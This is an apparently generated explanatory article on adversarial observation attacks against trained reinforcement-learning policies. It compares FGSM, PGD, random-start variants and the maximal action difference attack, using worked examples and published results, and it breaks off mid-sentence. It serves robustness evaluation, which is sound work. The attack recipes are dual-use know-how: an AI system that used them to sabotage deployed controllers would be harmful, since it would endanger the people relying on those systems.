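# Gradient attacks on trained reinforcement-learning policies: iteration, random starts, multi-start selection and Q-value minimisation

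## What does it mean to attack a trained policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the program to make the total reward as large as possible. The result is a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network. In 2017 Huang and colleagues showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to the observations can make policies that play Atari games act badly, much as small changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it.

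Researchers have since used these attacks as a test. They train a policy, freeze it, perturb its observations within a small bound and report how much reward it still collects. That reward depends on both the policy and how well the attacker searched for harmful perturbations.

### Policies, returns and Q-values

The inverted pendulum is a standard small control task in which the policy has to keep a pole upright on a cart that slides along a rail. The pole is hinged to the top of the cart. The state s consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the pole's angle and the speed at which each is changing. The action a is the force on the cart. The reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, and an episode ends when the pole tips too far or after 1,000 steps. The return is the total reward of an episode, so a perfect policy has a return of 1,000.

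The state value V(s) is the expected future reward from state s if the program follows the policy π. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the program takes action a in state s, whether or not π would choose it, and follows π afterwards. Both usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99 and no limit on the length of the episode, a policy that never drops the pole has V(s) = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

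Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right and the policy would push right. If the policy can recover from a push to the left, the pole never falls and Q(s, left) is also 100. If the push to the left makes a fall certain after ten more rewards, Q(s, left) is about 9.6. An error of the same size in the action can therefore leave the expected return unchanged or reduce it by about 90%.

Three training algorithms recur in the literature on attacks. DQN (deep Q-network) trains one network to estimate Q(s, a) for each action in a finite list, and takes the action with the highest estimate. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a policy network that outputs a single continuous action, and a second network, the critic, that estimates Q(s, a). PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a policy network that outputs a probability distribution over actions (usually a Gaussian for continuous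 control), and a critic that estimates only V(s). A policy trained with DDPG or PPO can run without its critic, so an attacker who has a copy of the policy may not have a usable estimate of Q-values.

### What the attacker may change

The usual formal setting comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They call it the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It adds to the ordinary setting an adversary ν, a function that takes the true state s and returns the observation ν(s) that the policy will receive. The adversary has to choose ν(s) from a perturbation set B(s), which lists everything it may show when the true state is s. The policy then acts on ν(s), while the environment moves on from s. For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the value of a state satisfies

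V^ν(s) = Σ_a π(a | ν(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) ( R(s, a, s′) + γ V^ν(s′) ),

where p gives the probability of the next state s′ and R the reward. The adversary enters this equation in one place only, inside the policy. The transition probabilities and the reward still depend on the true s.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the setting with a toy problem of three states and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the adversary can show the policy any state instead of the true one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and no adversary, the policy that always picks the rewarded action has a value of 100 from every state. The adversary can reduce this to 0 by always showing the policy a state where the opposite action is rewarded. A policy that picks either action with equal probability in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because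 it behaves the same whatever it observes.

Such an attack therefore works only through differences in how the policy acts across B(s). The same paper proves that the loss in value is at most a constant times the largest shift in the policy's action distribution within B(s), measured on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is very loose. For γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, the constant is 19,802. No value in the toy problem exceeds 100, so the bound is informative there only if the shift stays below about half a percentage point.

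An observation attack changes the policy's input without directly changing the true state, which distinguishes it from several related problems. If a GPS receiver gives a position two metres off, the car is still where it was, though a policy that relies on the reading may steer it into a wall. Similarly, altering pixels in an Atari frame does not move the ball in the game simulator. A robust Markov decision process leaves the observations alone and lets an adversary choose the transition probabilities, which suits questions about a heavier robot or a more slippery floor. Other researchers perturb the action before it reaches the environment, or add an opponent who acts in the same world and changes its state.

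*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets of attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The term "robust reinforcement learning" covers work on several of them, which can be confusing because a policy that copes well with extra friction may still fail when its observations are slightly wrong.

Much of the theory of SA-MDPs is about finding a policy that resists attack. Zhang and colleagues showed that a policy that is best in every state may not exist, and *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extends this negative result to policies that remember past observations. Testing a trained policy is a simpler problem because only the adversary varies.

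The tests nearly always assume a white-box attacker, who has the policy's weights and can compute how any function of its output changes with each coordinate of the observation. The attacker also knows the true state at every moment. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), gradient attacks are the greatest threat to neural networks in the white-box setting. The simplest is FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, while PGD takes several smaller steps. Few real intruders would have so much information, so the assumption makes more sense if one thinks of the attacker as a search for the worst sensor error that the perturbation budget permits, whether or not anyone would cause it on purpose.

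### The budget and its units

The perturbation set B(s) is usually a box around the true state s, containing every observation ŝ with ‖s − ŝ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm of s − ŝ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the attacker may change every coordinate at once, each by up to ε in either direction.

Using a single budget ε for all coordinates makes sense only if they share a scale, and the coordinates of raw physical states do not. Suppose the pole's angle normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 radians and the cart's speed with one of 0.5 metres per second (invented but plausible figures). A budget of 0.05 in raw units would let the attacker shift the angle by two and a half standard deviations but the speed by only a tenth of one. In their DDPG experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore divide each coordinate by its standard deviation,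 measured while an ordinary policy runs without an attacker, and apply ε to the result. For Atari they scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and set ε = 1/255, which is one brightness level on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

After normalisation, the budget ε is measured in standard deviations. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state has 11 coordinates, ε = 0.075 allows an error of up to 7.5% of a standard deviation in each coordinate. For Reacher, a simulated arm, the same paper uses ε = 1.5, which allows up to one and a half standard deviations in each coordinate and is not a small error. The budgets are therefore not comparable between tasks.

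Even within one task, giving every coordinate the same budget in standard deviations may not match real sensor errors, since a joint encoder may be far more precise than a velocity estimate. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) replaces the single ε with a separate radius for each coordinate, which can also vary with the state. Most published results are still based on the same ε for every coordinate.

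The box is also too large to search exhaustively. Trying ten values per coordinate takes 10,000 evaluations per step for the pendulum, 10¹¹ for Hopper and 10¹¹¹ for Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 coordinates. Attackers therefore follow gradients, but a gradient search can miss the worst point.

### Why a policy is not just another classifier

Schott and colleagues write the standard attack on a classifier as a constrained maximisation, in which the attacker looks for the altered input within the budget that changes the model's output the most. This closely matches what matters for a classifier, because each image has a correct label, a flipped label is an error, and one error has no effect on the next image.

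None of that applies directly to a policy, which has no correct label, only actions with better or worse consequences. Even a large change of action may have no consequence at all. Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on an ordinary DDPG policy for the inverted pendulum, all with ε = 0.3. The maximal action difference attack pushes the action as far as possible from the one the policy would have taken, but the policy still scored a perfect 1,000. The Robust Sarsa attack trains its own estimate of the policy's Q-values and searches for an observation that leads to a low-value action. Under this attack the pole fell in every episode, and the return was 92, which means that the pole stayed up for about 92 steps.

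Harm to a policy can also build up over several steps. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents that learn a model of their world, notes that a perturbation alters the action, which alters future states and therefore the accumulated return. In the pendulum example, a single recoverable push to the left has a Q-value of 100, the same as the right push. But Q(s, a) assumes that the policy acts on correct observations from the next step onwards, which is false when an attacker perturbs every step. Several pushes in a row can bring the pole down, even if each would be harmless if it were the last. *ARB4WM* also cites attacks that perturb only selected frames and still degrade behaviour over the long run, because a few moments in an episode matter far more than the rest.

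*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid world in which an agent walks to a target worth +1 past traps worth −1 each, and an adversary can shift the agent's observed position by one cell. Without the adversary, the agent reaches the target easily. Under the worst-case adversary, it repeatedly steps into a trap and never reaches the target, so its total reward falls without limit. The policy is a lookup table, so the failure isn't caused by a neural network.

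### An attacked return is an upper bound

The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest expected return that any adversary can force while staying inside B(s). Write J(ν) for the expected return under adversary ν. Then for every particular attacker ν that respects the budget,

worst-case return = min over all ν′ of J(ν′) ≤ J(ν).

The inequality holds by definition, because the minimum of a set cannot exceed any of its members. The worst-case return is a lower bound on the policy's return against any attacker within the budget, so the return against any one such attacker is an upper bound on the worst-case return.

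Zhang and colleagues trained SA-PPO, a version of PPO designed to resist perturbations. One SA-PPO policy for Hopper had an average return of 3,523 without an attack and 1,403 under the Robust Sarsa attack. Its worst-case return is therefore at most about 1,400, but it could be 1,390 or 50, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Saying that the policy retains 40% of its performance under attack is accurate only if the attack is named.

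How far a stronger attack can lower a policy's published reward under attack varies a good deal. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary by reinforcement learning and compared it with Robust Sarsa, until then their strongest attack. For an ordinary PPO policy on Ant, which earned 5,687 without an attack, the new adversary lowered the reward from 268 to −872, and the robot went from failing to advance to walking backwards. For an SA-PPO policy on Hopper, the reward fell only from 1,130 to 1,076, a difference well within sampling error. A reader could not have predicted from the earlier figures which policy's reward would fall more.

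A weak attack gives a valid but useless upper bound on the policy's worst-case return. The unattacked return is already an upper bound, because the attacker is always allowed to leave the observation unchanged, ν(s) = s. An attack that doesn't lower the return therefore adds nothing. Four of the five attacks on the pendulum policy did not lower it. A researcher who had run only those four would have reported a perfect score under attack, even though another attack with the same budget makes the policy fail in under a tenth of an episode.

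Upper bounds also don't settle which of two policies is more robust. Zhang and colleagues trained SA-PPO for Hopper in two ways, with a sampling method and with a convex relaxation. Under the maximal action difference attack, the convex version has the higher return, 3,443 against 2,997. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, it has the lower return, 1,236 against 1,403. The Robust Sarsa results are the tighter bounds, but a stronger attack could reverse the order again. Showing that a policy's return stays above some level requires a certificate, a proof that covers all of B(s), and for most control tasks nobody has one for the return.

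The qualification about sampling error matters in practice because experiments can only estimate J(ν) by averaging over a finite number of episodes. The Hopper figure of 1,403 comes from 50 episodes with a standard deviation of 55, so its standard error is about 8 and the bound is reliable. The corresponding policy for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, averaged 2,606 with a standard deviation of 1,256. Its standard error is about 178, so the true attacked return could easily be a few hundred points higher or lower.

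Trying many attackers and reporting the lowest average adds a further bias, because the lowest average is partly due to luck. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs 2,328 attackers against each method in each environment and reports the minimum across three families of attack. It evaluates each attack over 1,000 episodes, which cuts the standard error to about 22% of what 50 episodes would give. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Running the selected attacker again on fresh episodes would remove it, and would add only one evaluation to the 2,328.

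## Is an iterated gradient attack stronger than a single step?

FGSM takes one gradient step on each observation, while PGD takes several, usually between 4 and 50 in the work on Atari games. PGD tends to reach a higher attack loss, the quantity whose gradient the attacker follows, and researchers generally treat it as the stronger attack. But its definition doesn't guarantee a higher loss, and a higher loss need not mean a lower return. In one set of Atari results from 2021, the policy earned more reward under ten steps than under a single step in slightly over half of the comparisons.

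### One step: FGSM

Write δ = ŝ − s for the perturbation and L(δ) for the attack loss. Close to the true state, the loss is roughly linear:

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + Σ_i g_i δ_i,

where g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to coordinate i, taken at s. Because the box limits each δ_i separately, the attacker can maximise the sum one coordinate at a time. The best choice is δ_i = ε where g_i is positive and δ_i = −ε where it is negative, or in short

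δ = ε · sign(g).

This is FGSM. It raises the linear estimate of the loss by ε Σ_i |g_i|, the most that any perturbation in the box can. It uses only the sign of each derivative, so a coordinate with a derivative of 0.001 moves as far as one with a derivative of 10. If the loss were linear across the whole box, this single step would be the best possible attack.

The sum over coordinates also explains why tiny budgets work on images. A typical DQN for Atari receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the average absolute derivative is 0.01. With ε = 1/255, each pixel adds about 0.00004 to the loss on average, but together they add about 1.1.

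Some experiments use an ℓ2 budget instead, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes. The best step under a linear approximation then follows the gradient itself, δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, so most of the budget goes to coordinates with large derivatives. Papers often call this step FGSM too.

For a DQN, the usual attack loss comes from image classification. The attacker records a*, the action with the highest Q-value at the true state, and treats it as the correct label. It converts the Q-values at the perturbed observation into probabilities with the softmax function,

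p_a = exp Q(ŝ, a) / Σ_b exp Q(ŝ, b),

and the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_a*. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, then p_a* is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. A perturbation that makes the two Q-values equal raises the loss to log 2 ≈ 0.69, and anything beyond that changes the action.

With more than two actions, no single loss threshold determines whether the DQN switches actions. If the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the original action still has over half the probability, so the DQN still takes it. If the loss is above log n, where n is the number of actions, the DQN must have switched. In a game with six actions, log n is about 1.79, so either outcome is possible between 0.69 and 1.79. A perturbation can therefore fail to change the action even though its loss is higher than that of one that succeeds.

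### Several steps: PGD

PGD starts from an observation ŝ⁰, here the true state s, and repeats four operations K times:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss at the current observation ŝᵏ.
2. Keep only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient.
3. Move every coordinate by the step size η in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into B(s). For a box, this means resetting any coordinate that has gone too far to s_i + ε or s_i − ε. Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1.

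The attacker then returns either the last observation or the one with the highest loss during the iterations. This attack computes K gradients at every step of the episode, while FGSM computes one.

*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) defines PGD as k successive FGSM steps of size ε/k, each followed by a projection. Zhang and colleagues give the same step size, ε/K, as the typical choice for their DQN attack, which also starts at the true state. With these settings, the attack can move each coordinate by at most K × ε/K = ε, so the projection onto the box has no effect.

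A one-dimensional example shows how extra steps can help. Let ε = 1 and L(δ) = δ − 0.8δ². The slope is 1 − 1.6δ, so the loss peaks at 0.3125 when δ = 0.625. FGSM uses only the slope at zero, which is positive, so it overshoots the peak and lands at δ = 1, where the loss is 0.2. PGD with four steps of 0.25 moves to 0.25, 0.5 and then 0.75. The slope at 0.75 is negative, so the fourth step goes back to 0.5, where the loss is 0.3.

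Other numbers of steps give the following results, always with a step size of ε/K:

| Steps K | Step size | Final δ | Loss at final δ | Highest loss along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (FGSM) | 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.244 | 0.311 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.312 | 0.312 |

Two steps end where FGSM does. The first step reaches δ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.3, but the slope there is still slightly positive and the second step goes too far. An attacker can avoid this with almost no extra computation by keeping the best observation found. The DQN attack in Zhang and colleagues returns the last observation instead.

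### How small steps can lose

When the step size is ε/K, a coordinate reaches the edge of the box only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign is positive for seven of ten steps and negative for the other three, the coordinate moves forward by 0.7ε and back by 0.3ε, ending at 0.4ε. FGSM would have moved it the full ε. Such sign changes are likely in a neural network because the derivative for one pixel depends on the values of all the other pixels, which are also changing.

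In the quadratic example, the sign changed because the attack had passed the maximum, so the shorter move was not a mistake. But it can be a mistake when the sign changes because of a small ripple on a long slope. Suppose L(δ) = δ + 0.1 sin(40δ), again with ε = 1. The loss rises by about 1 across the budget, with small ripples. FGSM moves to δ = 1 and reaches a loss of 1.07. With ten steps of 0.1, the first step goes to 0.1, where the slope is negative, so the second returns to 0. The attack keeps alternating between these two points and ends at 0, with a loss of zero. Keeping the best observation hardly helps, since the loss at δ = 0.1 is only 0.02.

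With a larger step size, each coordinate can move further, and the projection starts to affect where it ends. With ten steps of 0.25ε, a coordinate with seven positive signs and three negative ones can end anywhere from 0.25ε to ε, depending on the order of the signs. An attacker can also evaluate the FGSM point as one more candidate and keep whichever has the higher loss, which ensures that this version of PGD never has a lower attack loss than FGSM.

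In image observations, an FGSM step at ε = 1/255 changes a pixel by one full brightness level, whereas PGD might change it by a fraction, such as 0.4 of a level. Converting the frame to an ordinary 8-bit image format would round the 0.4 change to zero but keep the full-level change. Zhang and colleagues perturb the scaled pixel values directly, so fractions of a level reach the network.

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) gives some early evidence that the loss of a real policy can be this uneven. Kos and Song used FGSM to attack a Pong policy trained with A3C, which, like PPO, learns a policy and a state-value critic. For a single frame, they plotted the policy's action at many points on a plane through the original image. One axis followed the FGSM direction and the other a random perpendicular direction. The plot showed small regions of different actions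 next to each other. A long step across such a plane can pass over a region where the action changes and land in one where it doesn't, and a series of short steps can turn back before reaching a region where it changes.

The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only one frame of one game. The policy also samples its actions at random, and Kos and Song plotted the most common of seven samples at each point, so some of the speckle may be sampling noise. They note that several of Pong's six actions have identical effects, but the plane was still fragmented when they merged these into "up", "down" and "do nothing". The duplicates also matter for the cross-entropy loss, because an attack can achieve a high loss without affecting the game by replacing "up" with another action that also means "up".

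### FGSM against ten-step PGD

The most useful published comparison is by Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They ran several attacks on Atari policies twice, once with FGSM and once with ten steps of PGD, under the same ℓ2 budget. The critic attack is designed to lower an estimated value. The deterministic version of the maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses the cross-entropy loss described above, and the stochastic version pushes the whole action distribution away from the original. Their own two-stage attack steers the victim towards the actions of a second policy trained to score as low as possible.

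The following average scores are for a policy trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Qbert, FGSM / PGD | SpaceInvaders, FGSM / PGD | BeamRider, FGSM / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,564 | 634 | 15,222 |
| Critic | 168 / 437 | 150.0 / 148.4 | 208 / 248 |
| Deterministic MAD | 193 / 412 | 109.4 / 140.4 | 280 / 416 |
| Stochastic MAD | 156 / 341 | 183.0 / 132.8 | 529 / 586 |
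| Two-stage | 47 / 301 | 80.4 / 26.6 | 455 / 188 |

FGSM leaves the lower score in eight of the twelve comparisons. The paper has similar results for policies trained with DQN and PPO. PGD leaves the lower score in 14 of the 30 total comparisons, leaving out Pong, where nearly every attack pushes the score to or near its minimum of −21. Qiaoben and colleagues nevertheless conclude that PGD is generally stronger. The results as a whole don't fit that conclusion, though those for their two-stage attack on DQN policies do. In that attack, PGD cuts the score from 194 to 14 on Qbert, from 47 to 0 on SpaceInvaders and from 308 to 7 on BeamRider.

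Many of these differences are too small to interpret, because each average comes from only five episodes. Under the two-stage attack on SpaceInvaders, the gap between 80.4 and 26.6 is less than two standard errors. Under the critic attack on Qbert, the gap between 168 and 437 is about four standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Both attacks were still effective in practice, since PGD removed 97% of the unattacked score of 13,564 and FGSM removed 99%.

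Ten-step PGD is weaker than a single step against the A2C policy on Qbert with all four attack losses, so it is unlikely that any one loss is the cause. The game alone can't be the cause either, because PGD is stronger with all four losses against the DQN policy on Qbert, though three of those margins are well within the noise.

Unused budget is a plausible cause. The paper's PGD attack starts at the unperturbed observation and takes fixed-length steps along the gradient. If each of the ten steps were a tenth of the budget, the attack would use the whole budget only by moving in a straight line, and would end at 1/√10 of the budget, or about 32%, if every step were at right angles to all the earlier ones. The paper gives no numerical step size, and much larger steps would have reached the edge of the budget anyway, so we can't tell whether this happened.

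PGD may also have reached a higher attack loss than FGSM and still lowered the score less. The two MAD losses measure only how far the policy has moved from its original choice, and that movement may do no harm, as on the pendulum. If FGSM found a fatal action with a loss of 0.8 and PGD a harmless one with a loss of 2.0, PGD would have raised the loss more, but the player would survive. For the DQN policy on SpaceInvaders, the deterministic MAD attack reduces the score to 79.5 with FGSM and 171.8 with PGD, a gap of about five standard errors. PGD could have optimised the wrong quantity better, or it could again have left some of its budget unused. We can't tell which, because Qiaoben and colleagues report scores but not attack losses.

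More recent work has not settled the question. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) compares FGSM with ten-step PGD (step size ε/K) on two environments with low-dimensional observations. It averages performance over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divides by the unattacked result, so a score of 1 means no harm. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task with eight observation coordinates, the DQN policy scores 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD, so the single step does more damage. For a policy trained with SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions), PGD does far more damage, with scores of 0.967 under FGSM and 0.590 under PGD.

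Mohan and colleagues explain the DQN result by saying that one gradient step is already enough to cross into a region where the policy acts differently. That would explain why FGSM works, but not why PGD works less well. Unused budget would explain the gap, since K steps of size ε/K may not reach the full budget, but the paper doesn't report how far the perturbations went. The DQN and SAC results also differ in budget as well as policy, because the paper uses an ℓ∞ budget for discrete actions and an ℓ2 budget for continuous ones. It tests only one trained policy for each algorithm. In its other environment, a highway driving task, neither attack reduces any policy's performance by more than about 3%, so those results are little help in judging which attack is stronger.

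### Do 50 steps do more than 10?

If PGD with a few steps doesn't find the worst perturbation, more steps might. Fischer and colleagues tested this in 2019 on five Atari games with 1, 4 and 50 steps, at a budget of about one brightness level. Extra steps could do little more damage to ordinary DQN policies, because a single step already reduced the score to 0 on Freeway and Road Runner and to −21, the lowest possible score, on Pong.

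The number of steps mattered more for a DQN that had seen perturbed frames during training. On Pong, this policy scored 20.5 without an attack, −5.8 under one step, −12.9 under four and −13.7 under 50. With 15 games per figure, the drop from one step to four is well outside sampling error, but the further drop to 50 is not. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that iteration helps against a partly robust policy. Testing with FGSM alone would have considerably overstated this policy's robustness.

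Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check in 2020 on SA-DQN, their version of DQN that resists perturbations. They attacked all their Atari policies with ten steps of PGD, and attacked the ones they had trained with a convex relaxation with 50 steps as well. The extra steps did not reduce the reward:

| Game | No attack | 10 steps | 50 steps | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
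| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

The certification results in the last column limit what the other columns can show about iteration. An action is certified if a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget can change it. On Freeway and Pong, every action during the test episodes was certified, so any attack within the budget would have given the same result, regardless of the number of steps. On BankHeist, only 1.6% of actions were uncertified. RoadRunner is the only one of the four games where 50 steps had much room to do better than ten, and the reward there was the same for both to within sampling error. A missing certificate doesn't mean that a harmful perturbation exists, because the proof method is conservative.

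The SA-DQN policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD would have been a more informative target for the 50-step attack. None of their actions were certified, and ten steps already lowered the reward from 33.9 to 23.7 on Freeway and from 34,032 to 20,402 on RoadRunner. Whether 50 steps would have lowered it further is unknown.

The same comparison includes results for a rival method, which Zhang and colleagues label imitation learning. These come from Fischer and colleagues, who trained a second network to copy a DQN's choices even on attacked frames. The figures are for four steps of PGD, and Zhang and colleagues note that this is a weaker attack than their own. A reader might suspect that the mismatch flatters the rival. The original paper also has 50-step results for the same policies, so we can check:

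| Game | Imitation learning, 4 steps | Imitation learning, 50 steps | SA-DQN (convex), 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 32.5 | 31.8 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 191 | 132 | 1,235 |
| RoadRunner | 5,753 | 5,147 | 44,678 |

The mismatch matters very little. The imitation policy stays slightly ahead on Freeway, but it stays far behind on the other two games, mostly because it scored only 239 and 12,107 on them without any attack. Its drop on BankHeist from 191 to 132 is smaller than one standard error, because its scores vary so much from episode to episode.

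A flat result between 10 and 50 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, even where actions are not certified. When the step size is ε/K and the start is fixed, adding steps makes each one shorter, so the attack follows much the same path from the true state in finer detail and goes no further. In the ripple example, 50 steps end at δ = 0.04 with a loss of 0.140, and 500 steps end at δ = 0.044 with a loss of 0.142. The attack has converged only to the top of the first ripple, while the loss at δ = 1 is 1.07.

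## What does a random start add to a gradient attack?

FGSM and the version of PGD described above both start at the true state s. An attacker can instead start at a random point of B(s) and compute the first gradient there. If the loss is nearly linear, a random start makes a single step weaker, because the random movement uses up some of the budget. If the gradient at s is misleading, a random start can make the attack much stronger. Some attacks cannot leave s without one, because their gradient there is exactly zero.

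A random start helps a gradient attack only when it leads the search to a better perturbation. Zhang and colleagues prove that some deterministic adversary is always at least as strong as any random one, so randomness itself gives the attacker no advantage.

### Two recipes with similar names

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, introduced R+FGSM as an attack on image classifiers. In the notation used here, it has two parts:

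s′ = s + α · sign(z), where z is Gaussian noise,

ŝ = s′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(s′)).

The random step moves every coordinate by exactly α, up or down with equal probability. The attack then takes a gradient step from the new point. Together the two steps move a coordinate by at most ε, so the attack needs no projection onto the box. Tramèr and colleagues set α = ε/2, so every coordinate ends at s_i + ε, s_i − ε or back at s_i.

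Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, use a different recipe. They draw the starting perturbation u uniformly from the whole box, take a gradient step of size α and clip the result to the box, as PGD does:

δ = clip(u + α · sign(∇L(s + u))), with each u_i uniform between −ε and ε.

Here α is the size of the gradient step, whereas in R+FGSM it is the size of the random step. Wong and colleagues recommend α = 1.25ε. From here on, "random-start FGSM" means this second method.

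The RFGSM attack in the library *Torchattacks* (2020) has a setting for the number of gradient steps, and the library's example sets it to two. A published result labelled RFGSM may therefore come from an iterated attack.

### What a random start costs

If the loss is linear across the box, FGSM is the best possible attack. The random step in R+FGSM is then as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so on average the loss increases only through the gradient step of size ε − α. With α = ε/2, the mean increase is half of FGSM's.

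For random-start FGSM, take a coordinate with a positive derivative. It starts at u and ends at u + α, or at ε if that is smaller. Averaging over u gives a mean movement of

α − α²/(4ε), for α between 0 and 2ε.

With α = ε, this average is 0.75ε. Half of the coordinates start on the helpful side and reach the edge of the box, at ε. The other half start on the wrong side and end between 0 and ε, at 0.5ε on average.

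| Attack | Mean gain on a linear loss | Length of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| R+FGSM, α = ε/2 | 50% | 71% |
| Random-start FGSM, α = ε | 75% | 82% |
| Random-start FGSM, α = 1.25ε | 86% | 89% |
| Random-start FGSM, α = 2ε | 100% | 100% |

The last column gives the ℓ2 length as a share of FGSM's. For random-start FGSM it comes from a lemma by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. With d coordinates, they prove that the expected length is at most

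√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)),

and that this never exceeds FGSM's length of √d · ε. Their simulations show that the bound becomes tighter as d grows. The gain is smaller than the length because the length counts all movement, including movement that lowers the loss.

With α = 2ε, the gradient step is as wide as the box, so every coordinate ends at an edge wherever it started. The attack is then identical to FGSM on a linear loss, but on a curved loss the start still matters because it determines where the attacker computes the gradient. This version uses the full budget without relying on the gradient at s.

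In high dimensions, the gain from a single random start stays close to these averages. For an Atari observation with 28,224 pixels and equal derivatives, the gain at α = ε is nearly always within half a percentage point of 75%. For Hopper, with 11 coordinates, the standard deviation is about ten percentage points. Even there, the attack matches FGSM only if all 11 coordinates start on the helpful side, which has a 1 in 2,048 chance of happening.

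Taking more steps doesn't automatically make up for the attack strength lost to a random start. Ten steps of ε/10 cover the same distance as one step of ε, so on a linear loss, PGD with ten such steps from a uniform start also averages 75% of the maximum increase. If the steps add up to at least 2ε, every coordinate can reach the loss-maximising edge of the ε-box from any start.

### Misleading gradients near the true state

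Gradient masking means that the gradient at an input gives little useful information about where the loss is high. Suppose ε = 1 and the loss has a slope of 1 everywhere except within 0.05 of the true state, where the slope is −1. The loss is zero at the true state and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at δ = 1. The attacks do as follows:

- FGSM uses the negative slope at zero and goes to δ = −1, where the loss is −0.9.
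- PGD with ten steps of 0.1 alternates between −0.1 and 0 and ends with a loss of 0.
- R+FGSM with α = 0.5 ends at δ = 1 or δ = 0, with an average loss of 0.45.
- Random-start FGSM averages 0.56 with α = ε and 0.81 with α = 2ε. With the larger step, 95% of starts reach the maximum.

Tramèr and colleagues found something similar in classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Two of their five networks had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images as well as ordinary ones. The perturbations came from a one-step attack that moves an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They compared this attack with two others that divide the budget in half. One takes a random step and then a gradient step, and the other takes two gradient steps. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified.

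| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The random step makes the attack stronger on all five networks, even though it would halve the gain if the loss were linear. The effect is largest for the adversarially trained Inception v3, which misclassifies 22.0% of unperturbed images. The ordinary one-step attack raises that error rate by less than five percentage points, while the randomised one raises it by 43.

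On that network, the randomised attack also beats the one with two gradient steps. The two attacks differ only in their first step, so a random step there was more useful than one along the network's gradient. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that random guesses shouldn't give better directions than true gradients, so a result like this is a sign of gradient masking.

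Adversarial training with a single-step attack can cause masking because a network can do well in it without becoming robust. Its loss can instead develop sharp curvature around each input, so that the single step lands somewhere harmless. Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of this in Inception v3. After adversarial training, the loss under the one-step attack was 7% of the highest loss they could find, down from 19% before. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat.

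They also attacked the trained network with perturbations computed on an undefended Inception v4. These caused an error rate of 36.3%, against 26.6% for perturbations from the network's own gradients. An attacker with full access to a network should not do worse than one who has never seen it. A tester can make the same comparison for a policy by computing perturbations on a second policy for the same task.

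### A zero gradient: the maximal action difference attack

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues uses as its attack loss the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action distributions at s and at ŝ, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. If a PPO policy's Gaussian has a mean μ(ŝ) and a covariance matrix Σ that doesn't depend on the observation, the divergence is

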